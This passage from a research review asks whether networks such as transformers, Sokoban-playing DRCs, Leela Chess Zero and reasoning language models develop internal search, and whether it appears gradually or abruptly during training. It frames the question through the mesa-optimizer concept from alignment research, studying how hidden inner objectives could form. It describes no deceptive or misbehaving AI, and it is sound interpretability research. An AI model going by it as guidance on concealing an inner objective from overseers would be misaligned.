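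A threshold can be real even if a network can cross it in both directions, as water freezes and melts at a definite temperature. In the Markov-chain experiments, the induction head formed abruptly and lost its influence slowly. Ruthenis could also reply that copying symbols falls far short of the generality he means. But a sharp transition does not by itself show that the new mechanism will last. A developer who looked only at the final network might find no in-context learner, even though one had determined the network's answers for much of training.

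### Whether an inner learner is an optimizer

Von Oswald and colleagues describe their transformers as "a concrete toy model where mesa-optimization occurs", but the 2019 definition requires a search with an explicit objective. The one-layer network computes a single sum. It never calculates the error $L$ or compares two values of $\phi$, and it doesn't need to compute $\phi$ at all. One could also describe the sum as a weighted total of what followed similar items, without mentioning an objective.

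But ordinary gradient descent doesn't try out alternatives either, and Hubinger and colleagues still count it as an optimizer. If repeated improvement towards an objective is enough to make something an optimizer, there is a much stronger case for calling the seven-layer network an optimizer than the one-layer network, and there is no obvious number of layers at which a network becomes one.

Gibson and colleagues' memorizing networks weigh a list of stored chains by how well each one fits the sequence so far. Their first layers produce a summary of the sequence, called a task vector, from which a simple decoder can recover how probable each chain is. When the researchers replaced one sequence's task vector with another's, the network predicted according to the other sequence's chain. This is closer to search than what an induction head does, although only the induction head generalizes to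 new chains.

Even on a generous reading, we can learn little from these systems about the danger that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. In von Oswald's experiments, the inner objective and the training objective are both to predict the sequence accurately, so they do not conflict. The inner process also selects a model of the data rather than choosing actions by their consequences.

### From small transformers to language models

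Some of these mechanisms have counterparts in language models. Minegishi and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, two labelled film reviews and asked it to classify a third, the query. Attention from the labels to their reviews was strongest in early layers and attention from the query to the labels in later ones, the same order as in their small network. Other researchers have found task vectors in large models. Both results come from fully trained models, and attention patterns alone do not prove that a model uses the circuit they suggest.

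In-context learning also fades outside artificial tasks. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) followed models similar to BERT, an early language model, as they trained on ordinary text, and tested whether they inferred a word's part of speech from its context or from memory. Their ability to infer it from context fell to chance for entirely new words after relatively few training steps, but declined much more slowly for familiar words. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explained the rise and fall of in-context learning with a model that chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses stored information. By fine-tuning a large language model on different collections of prompts, they could make it use context or stored information in similar ways.

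The case for inner gradient descent in language models is weaker. Von Oswald and colleagues used continuous numbers and rules for which fitting a linear model is nearly ideal, and they say more work is needed outside such controlled settings. They also showed that copying from the closest match, as an induction head does, becomes much less accurate than a linear fit as the lists of numbers get longer. This is a reason to expect training on their tasks to favor gradient descent, but a language model often needs to match a particular word or name, which an induction head does well.

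The size and variety of language data could also change how the transition looks. Gibson and colleagues expect longer-range patterns and deeper networks to produce a series of separate transitions. If a language model acquires many circuits at different times, each could form abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, as happened on a small scale in Minegishi's two-head network. Minegishi's analysis of GPT2-XL could not test this because it included no checkpoints from earlier in training.

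## Planning in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Networks that play games have to choose actions, unlike in-context learners, and researchers have looked for search inside several of them. A network that plays Sokoban gives the best evidence about how such search develops, because researchers examined it during training as well as afterwards.

Sokoban is a warehouse puzzle in which the player has to push every box onto a target square. A typical level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box that ends up in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck. Pushing the nearest box towards the nearest target is a reasonable heuristic, but it can make a level unsolvable in this way.

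In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that learns to play Sokoban well. The version that later researchers studied most closely has three layers and runs through all of them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. The network uses the same weights at every tick and keeps a memory from one tick to the next. This memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. The network updates a square's numbers mostly from the numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours.

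The DRC learns from rewards alone. Its engineers gave it no simulator for trying out moves and no search procedure, whereas MuZero, a DeepMind system, plans with a programmed tree search. The DRC can also repeat a step with the same weights, so it avoids the main obstacle that led Hobbhahn and Peigné to expect little clean search in networks.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

DRC networks outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when they get extra time before the first move. Both suggest planning, but a large set of heuristics might also explain them. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC network to find out whether it plans. To count as planning, the network had to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the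 result. These requirements are close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, but they don't include an explicitly represented objective.

They trained probes to answer two questions about every square of the board:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square?

Each question has five possible answers: the four directions and "never". A probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, so it has 32 × 5 = 160 weights, too few to work out a route by itself. The probes performed far better than similar probes that read only the board. Letting a probe also read the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved it, which suggests that the network stores its predictions about a square at that square.

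Bush's team drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, which mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Drawing them at each tick showed how the plan formed. In one level, the shortest route for a box led down a corridor, but a box in the corridor would have cut the player off from another box and its target. The network's plan included this route at the first tick and replaced it with a longer one over the following ticks. In other levels, the network at first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

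The paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places during the same tick. If each growing end adds one square per tick, a 12-square route takes six ticks from both ends instead of 12 from one.

The examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the network revises a plan in ordinary play. But they suggest that the network has a procedure that works outside its training levels. It formed plans in levels with five or six boxes, and it changed its plan when a new wall blocked a route. It even connected boxes to targets in levels with the player removed. In some of these levels it later lost the plan, and the researchers could not explain why.

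### Changing the plan to change the moves

To check whether the network acts on the plan, Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels in which the player, or a box, could take a short route or a long one. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory of the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random patterns of similar size.

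| Layer changed | Player's path, probe pattern | Player's path, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence is strongest in the last layer. The box results in the first layer are less convincing because random patterns worked more than half as often as the probe's.

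Another test used the same method to improve the network's play. In these levels, one box and its target are next to each other at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the nearby box onto its target looks attractive but blocks the corridor. The network solved none of the 200 levels without extra computing time and the vast majority with it. The researchers withheld the extra time and changed the network's memory for the entrance square so that its plan included the player stepping there. At suitable layers and strengths, this change let the network solve levels that it otherwise failed.

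### What extra thinking time reveals

Researchers give the network thinking time by making the player stand still at the start of a level while the network keeps running. Five such steps add 15 ticks. In 1,000 games, the plans decoded with probes predicted what the network later did more and more accurately as these ticks passed.

Improvement with time is by itself weak evidence of search, because a network of heuristics might also improve if its memory needed several ticks to settle, or if one heuristic corrected another's mistakes. How much time the network needs is more informative. Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor in levels where an obvious first push would block the corridor, and measured how many thinking steps the network needed to solve at least half the levels.

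| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four additional squares took one more thinking step, or three ticks. The probes showed that this was because the planned path grew backwards from the box at the far end, and the network changed its first move once the path reached the entrance. We would expect this of a search that spreads at a limited speed, but there is no obvious reason why a heuristic that merely needed time to settle would follow the same pattern.

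An earlier study, from 2024, found that a DRC network often pauses for a few steps before acting, which gives it more time to compute, and that its plan changes more quickly during those pauses.

### When planning appears in training

To find out when these abilities developed, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million of the 250 million moves in training. They trained new probes for each checkpoint and scored the probes' predictions. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network failed without thinking time but solved with five thinking steps.

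In all three layers, the quality of the information about future moves in a checkpoint's memory correlated strongly with how much the checkpoint gained from thinking time, and the gain became reliable only once that information was fairly well developed.

The correlation is good evidence that the two abilities belong to one mechanism, but it doesn't show how quickly they developed. The main plot has one point for each checkpoint and no time axis, so the points could have fallen along the same line whether both abilities developed within five checkpoints or gradually over all 50.

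Most of the measured change came early in training. The information about future moves largely appeared near the start, then improved slightly between 50 million moves and the end of training, the last four fifths of the run. The ability to improve a plan with extra time, which the researchers measured by comparing the plan after the first and fifteenth ticks, also appeared early. The network began to solve more levels with thinking time at about the same point.

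Planning therefore did not develop at an even pace over the whole run. But it could still have risen steadily over many early checkpoints, and any change that took less than a million moves could have happened between two checkpoints. The timing fits both a threshold that the network crossed early and a component that grew smoothly and soon reached the point where further growth helped little.

Some of the early rise in the probe scores may also reflect more consistent behaviour rather than better planning. The probes predict the network's future moves, and a barely trained network moves almost at random, so its moves are hard to predict from any information. The comparison between ticks is better evidence of planning because it measures improvement within a single checkpoint.

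In the Sokoban network, better plans and better results from thinking time appeared together, at least to within the spacing of the checkpoints. Ruthenis predicted that a search mechanism might form long before it affects behaviour, but there was no sign of a long hidden phase like the one in grokking. This may be because a plan helps a Sokoban player as soon as it is roughly right, so training would reinforce a connection between the plan and the moves. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the experiments that changed the plan used the finished network. They don't show what share of its moves the plan controlled at each checkpoint, or how well the network's other heuristics would have played without it.

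### A search built from local rules

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure in another DRC network of the same design. They could read its plan without probes. The network's three layers store 96 numbers for each square, one in each of 96 channels, and each channel has its own role. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. The team found 59 channels that hold parts of routes. When they erased the memory these channels carry from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it in the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. The difference isn't just due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the route channels still caused a fall of 41.3%.

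The network builds a route in four stages:

1. Weights that read the board mark squares next to boxes and targets as the beginnings of routes.
2. Other weights extend each mark by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They favour straight lines, and weaker ones allow a route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension weights carry these values back along a route and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
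4. If two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress one another until the stronger one wins.

Each of these rules depends only on a few neighbouring squares. "If a box will go right from here, mark the next square too" is a heuristic in Sodium's broad sense, but together the rules generate routes, discard those that fail and choose among the rest. The network searches by applying these heuristics, so we shouldn't expect to find a moment when search replaced them.

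This structure suggests how training could produce search gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that every extension multiplies the strength of a mark by $g$, and that a mark weaker than 0.1 has no effect. A route can then grow to

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln g} \qquad (0 < g < 1)$$

squares, rounded down. That is 3 squares when $g$ is 0.5, 6 when it is 0.7 and 21 when it is 0.9. At $g = 1$ there is no limit. If training raised $g$ steadily, every increase would help with some levels, but the reach of the search would grow faster and faster. A test that needed routes of 15 squares would show no success until $g$ reached about 0.86. The search would seem to appear suddenly in that test, although the network had used the same rules throughout.

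The real network is more complicated, but the strength of the extension weights limits its reach. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, it could keep longer routes stable and solved a 40-by-40 level. They examined finished networks, so nobody knows whether these weights grew steadily during training. Still, short routes are useful before long ones are possible, and partial benefits of this kind make an algorithm reachable by small steps.

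Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that the network is conclusive evidence that mesa-optimizers that choose actions exist. They regard the values in the route channels as a learned measure of how good each move is. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network chooses the stronger route.

The claim is reasonable, but the objective is only partly explicit. In training, each move loses the player 0.1 points, so shorter solutions earn more. The values in the channels don't depend on a route's length, however. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer ticks and so get established first. The team used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The preference for reaching targets is therefore visible in the channels, while the preference for short routes is a by-product of how the search runs.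 Under a strict reading of the 2019 wording, the network could count as an optimizer for reaching targets but not for taking short routes.

The network is also tidier than Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted. It applies the same few rules all over the board and repeats them at every tick. It is still messy in places, with a built-in bias that breaks ties between equally good routes and 21 channels for which the team could find no clear function. They found the same kinds of extension and selection weights in four other networks that started from different random weights, so this solution wasn't an accident of one run. But the architecture makes it especially easy to learn, because each layer applies the same weights to every square and the network reuses them at every tick, so a rule learned once works everywhere and repeats without further learning. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of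 planning in a Sokoban network with a standard feed-forward architecture, so the loop may be helpful but not essential.

### Looking ahead in a single pass

Chess networks are a harder test. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines a network with a programmed tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it suggests moves from a single forward pass. With the tree search switched off, the network still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

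Other chess networks play without any programmed search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on evaluations from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and it played about as well as Leela's network. As with AlphaGo Zero, such play could come from heuristics that only approximate a search. Unlike the Sokoban networks, both chess networks were trained on the results of a search. Stockfish searches to produce its evaluations, and Leela's network learned to predict moves that an earlier network had chosen with the help of tree search.

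Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's network looks ahead in positions where heuristics are likely to fail. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move, and removed those a weaker network could solve. They also removed those Leela failed to solve, because it might not represent the right continuation in them. This left about 22,500. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The first move is good because it allows the third, counting both players' moves.

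Leela's network keeps separate information for each of the 64 squares. Jenner's team changed a detail of each puzzle, such as the position of one piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but the weaker network's hardly did. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the information on one square with that from the altered puzzle. Replacing the information in layer 10 on the square where the third move ends reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares that were neither the altered square nor the destination of the first or third move had an average effect of only 0.55. If the network ignored future moves, the third move's destination should not matter much more than other squares.

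They also found that one attention head in layer 12 often carries some of this information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. Setting the attention value for this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

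This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move, but only in some positions. The selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line of play. They did not test whether the network compares that line with other lines, and they would require such a comparison before calling the process search.

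### More moves and more than one line

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could still predict the seventh move's destination, with low accuracy but better than on an untrained network. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the look-ahead.

How far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the kind of position. The attention head that Jenner's team found matters most when the first two of three consecutive moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere, as when an opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It matters less when all three squares differ, and hardly at all when the last two moves share a square. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

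Sodium asked whether Leela looks ahead in general or has memorized patterns, and Cruz's results support a position between the two. The head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it involves moves one to three or moves three to five, so the network doesn't need a separate memorized pattern for each stage of a line. But a fully general search would not depend so much on which moves land on the same square.

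Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network gave probabilities of about one half each. Disturbing the information on the square where one line's third move would end often made the network more likely to choose the other line. In some positions, the attention head carried information back along each line separately. The network therefore seems to compute some consequences of both moves and choose the better-supported one.

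The network compares two candidates by what they lead to, which comes closer to the 2019 definition than following one line does. Nobody has shown that it generates and compares candidates in most positions. Cruz concedes that the behaviour could be true planning or a sophisticated form of pattern matching. The dispute may have no clear answer for a network that looks seven moves ahead in some arrangements and hardly at all in others. Hobbhahn and Peigné expected this unevenness from a network that mixes heuristics with pieces of search.

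### When heuristics overrule the search

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, showed that Leela's network sometimes doesn't play the moves its search mechanism finds. They worked out which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. The rating of these moves rises only from 993 to 1,117 Elo, the standard rating scale for chess, between layers 5 and 11, then climbs rapidly to 2,268 in the complete network. This change happens within a single forward pass, so it isn't evidence of a sudden change during training.

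Sandmann's team call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move was the network's first choice at a middle or late layer but not in its final output. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, except that the network's final answer had to be wrong. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Nearly half ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

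The look-ahead mechanism worked in these puzzles too. The square where the third move would end was again unusually important, and the same attention head carried information back from it. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The network's separate estimate of who will win also favoured the correct move in 97% of cases, even though the network played a different one.

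Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that protect the network's own king or reduce the opponent's threats over moves that create threats. This preference was stronger in the later layers. To test whether it caused the errors, they altered the network's activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

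In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression more than ordinary games do, so a preference for safety may be useful overall. The team has not worked out exactly how the late layers produce this preference, and steering may do more than remove it. Steering did work much better than altering the activity in random directions.

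The training objective doesn't explain these failures. Leela's training data comes from a tree search, and when the team ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93% of the search effort went to the correct move on average. Training on these positions would therefore have rewarded the correct move, but such positions are probably too rare for training to have corrected a habit that works well in other positions.

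This is a concrete example of a possibility Ruthenis raised, that a network could contain a capable mechanism but have heuristics that override it. The parallel is limited, because Leela's look-ahead is specific to chess and isn't a small, seldom-used component. Without steering, the network solved 88.6% of the broader set of 10,000 puzzles, and the reported figures imply that only about 450 were forgotten. Look-ahead probably contributes to many of the correct answers, and the late layers override it in a minority of unusual positions.

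To measure how far a network relies on search, a researcher therefore has to test both whether the search mechanism finds a good move and whether the network then plays it. Changing the player's stored path in the Sokoban network nearly always changed the route, but in Leela a correct line can be present and active without determining the move. The quality of a move alone doesn't show whether the network looked ahead.

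The chess experiments used fully trained networks, so they don't show whether look-ahead formed before it influenced the choice of move, or whether the preference for safety came first. Researchers could repeat the experiments on checkpoints saved during training. The probe would show when information about the third move appeared, and cutting the attention head's connection would show when the choice of move began to depend on that information.

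In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. Concepts such as king safety describe the current position, and a network could become much better at judging them without looking any further ahead. If a probe for king safety improved suddenly during training, the network might only have learned a better heuristic, so tracking these concepts would not show whether planning develops gradually or suddenly.

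## Search in language models

Language models handle almost any subject, whereas the Sokoban and chess networks each play a single game. A language model could search within the forward pass that produces the next token (a word or part of a word), by weighing possible continuations. It might also search in the text it writes, by making an attempt, reading it back, finding a mistake and trying something else. Training may produce these two kinds of search in different ways.

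### A rhyme chosen before the line

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To test whether the model chose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, the team split its internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond mostly to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began.

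When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, and the line no longer included the "like a" that had led up to "rabbit". In 25 other poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

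Choosing one of two candidate rhymes resembles a very small search, but the experiments didn't show that the model scores each candidate by the line it would lead to.

The change in the earlier words matters because a model can hold information about a later word without using it to prepare for that word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word (forward planning), and that representation must also shape the words that lead up to it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was.

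### Does planning grow with size?

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the models in between improved smoothly with size.

The middle-sized models already had features for "accountant" that pushed them towards "an", but fewer of these features were active when the models failed. Multiplying the features' activity by five corrected many of the failures. The mechanism therefore existed in models that were too weak to use it consistently, much as the gradual view predicts.

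Couplets were harder. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect line endings caused it to retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen substituted a different sound at the end of the first line, the larger models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it prepared for it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn planning piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for different tasks, starting with common ones. This fits Hobbhahn and Peigné's prediction that a model would use different circuits for different games.

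Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They found planning in all 23 models they studied, which had 1 to 32 billion weights, though the smallest rhymed less well. In one test, they gave the model the second line of a couplet without its last word and without the first line. The model still supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had already made that rhyme more likely.

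The two teams used different measures, and Maar and colleagues also changed the model's activity wherever the change had the greatest effect. That was often the last word of the first line, which already gives the model the rhyme sound. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared that word with the line break after it. In the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme better in larger models. But replacing the activity there with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B produce that rhyme up to 63% of the time, and had almost no effect in any other model they tested, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

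In the Gemma family, the information at the line break increased steadily with model size, but it influenced the rhyme only in the largest model. Ma and Rui traced this influence to five attention heads. Replacing the output of one, two or three of them had almost no effect, but replacing all five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. Parts that work only together could be hard for gradient descent to build. But experiments on a finished model can't show whether the first heads were useful for something else while the others formed.

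There is less evidence about how planning changes with training. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" with no sign of having chosen the rhyme early. The same model sometimes planned when writing code. In one program that sorts pairs by their second element, it wrote a comma because it was preparing to write the "1" that selects that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

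They then compared this model, which had been through instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), with the version before it. The earlier version also planned, but less successfully, so the tuning seems to have improved planning that already existed. They couldn't tell whether planning had first appeared gradually or suddenly, because they compared only two points in training.

### A heuristic first, then all or nothing

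Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, followed individual training runs. They used a task like Frydenlund's, in which several arms extend from a central point and the target is at the end of one. Every problem in a run had the same depth, so a network could not learn on short arms first. It received credit only for the right first step.

A small transformer trained from scratch learned in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the central point, a heuristic that does no better than guessing among the arms. Then it either discovered the full method and reached perfect accuracy on new problems, or memorized the training problems and never improved on new ones. It discovered methods for problems up to three steps deep, and adding layers or attention heads didn't help.

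Much larger models did only slightly better. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps, and GPT-5.4 reached seven using examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted any performance reliably above chance as success. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but a model trained on five-step problems could solve problems with up to eight, so finding the method was harder than applying it.

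This is unusually direct evidence of an abrupt change from a heuristic to a multi-step algorithm within one run. But Xu and colleagues chose a task with no partial credit, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained networks on problems of mixed lengths, and those networks learned to look much further ahead. The small transformer also seems to work backwards from the target along the correct arm. This doesn't require comparing the arms, so the network isn't clearly searching in the 2019 sense.

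When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the backward steps, it learned within 20 training updates to solve problems 20 steps deep.

### How rewards lengthen reasoning

Nobody has to demonstrate each step for a model to learn to search in writing. Developers can use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and each attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

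$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $N$ is the number of attempts. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the successful ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25.

No term in this formula rewards checking or backtracking, but both can raise the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model's first approach works 60% of the time, and the model can recognize a failure and try once more with the same chance of success. Its overall chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. Responses that include a second try receive more reward on average than those that stop at a wrong answer, so training makes second tries more common and responses longer.

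DeepSeek reported this pattern in its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1. It trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to a base model, meaning a model trained only to predict text. As training went on, R1-Zero's responses became much longer, and it increasingly revisited its earlier steps and tried other approaches. In one response from partway through training, the model stopped while solving an equation to reconsider, and wrote that this was an "aha moment".

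The episode comes from one transcript, which can't show when the behaviour began or whether the base model had sometimes behaved the same way. Many people still took it as a sign that reinforcement learning had given the model a new way of reasoning.

### What base models could already do

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base models already had the ability. They measured pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than the version trained by reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts per problem.

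If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A base model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would solve 2% of them with one attempt each and 92% with 128. A trained model that always solved 80% of the problems and never solved the rest would score 80% with either number of attempts. Training would have made the model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it could ever solve.

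Some of the base models' successes could have been lucky guesses, so Yue's team read the solutions to 25 elementary problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Among 2,048 attempts at very hard competition problems, they also found long solutions in which the base model reflected on its own work. The team picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that reflection occurs without reinforcement learning, but not how often.

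These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning created backtracking from nothing. They are weaker evidence that a base model can already search well. When an experimenter samples 128 attempts from a model and a program picks out a correct one, the experimenter and the program are doing the search. Reinforcement learning can move some of that selection into the model, which then has to recognize a bad attempt without access to the answer.

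Other researchers have followed pass@$k$ during training, with conflicting results. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-weight model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success on single attempts continued to improve. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that pass@$k$ at the largest $k$ fell sharply for about 160 steps and then rose slowly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised pass@256 in three model families by giving the models a teacher's guidance, before reinforcement learning, on problems near the limit of their ability. That limit can therefore move, but here the teacher supplied the new reasoning.

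### A method that appears after a long plateau

The strongest counterexample to Yue's conclusion is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept only tapes with a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

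Training with a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the model, because every attempt failed, so every advantage was zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a machine passed. This helped for about 100 steps, although the model still produced almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

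The plateau by itself isn't evidence that training was building a new method. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses a method with probability $p$, that the method always works, and that everything else it tries fails. If training adjusts only $\theta$, the log odds of using the method, then the average reward is $p$, and gradient ascent gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

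Starting from 1%, $p$ takes about 95 time units to reach 10%, and starting from 0.1% it takes about 1,000. In both cases, going from 10% to 90% then takes only 27 more. The reward would stay low for a long time and then jump, even though the model had the complete method from the start.

The better evidence in Sun's experiment is that the model started with no successes and that pass-or-fail training failed until the model had first been trained with partial credit. The original model may still have had a tiny chance of finding a solution, since 128 failures can't rule that out. Sun and colleagues also measured only what the model could do, not its internal mechanism, so the jump could have come from a component that grew gradually.

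*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to take that possibility seriously. It proves that, in a simplified setting with problems of several lengths, a model that has mastered problems of one length makes almost no visible progress on much longer ones for a long time, then masters them quickly. During the plateau, training on the shorter problems continues to improve internal features that the model also needs for the longer ones.

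A model can also form a new method by combining parts it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every puzzle whose solution divides one number by another and adds a third, along with longer puzzles built on that pattern. After reinforcement learning on the rest, a model with 1.5 billion weights could still use the pattern, first in short puzzles and then in longer ones. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it hardly ever did so for puzzles that needed them.

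Training before reinforcement learning determines which parts are available. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models could apply a reasoning skill in a new kind of context only if they had seen at least a little of that context beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a related result from Gandhi and colleagues, in which a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning began to improve again after further training on text rich in particular reasoning behaviours.

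### Learning when to try something else

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning misses it. Their behaviour is a very simple relative of backtracking. A player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time, and the hammer does nothing. In a changed chest, only the hammer works. If a fraction $\nu$ of chests are changed, the probability that this one is changed after $k$ failures with the key is

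$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

When $\nu$ is 5%, this comes to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. The best policy is to switch to the hammer after two failures.

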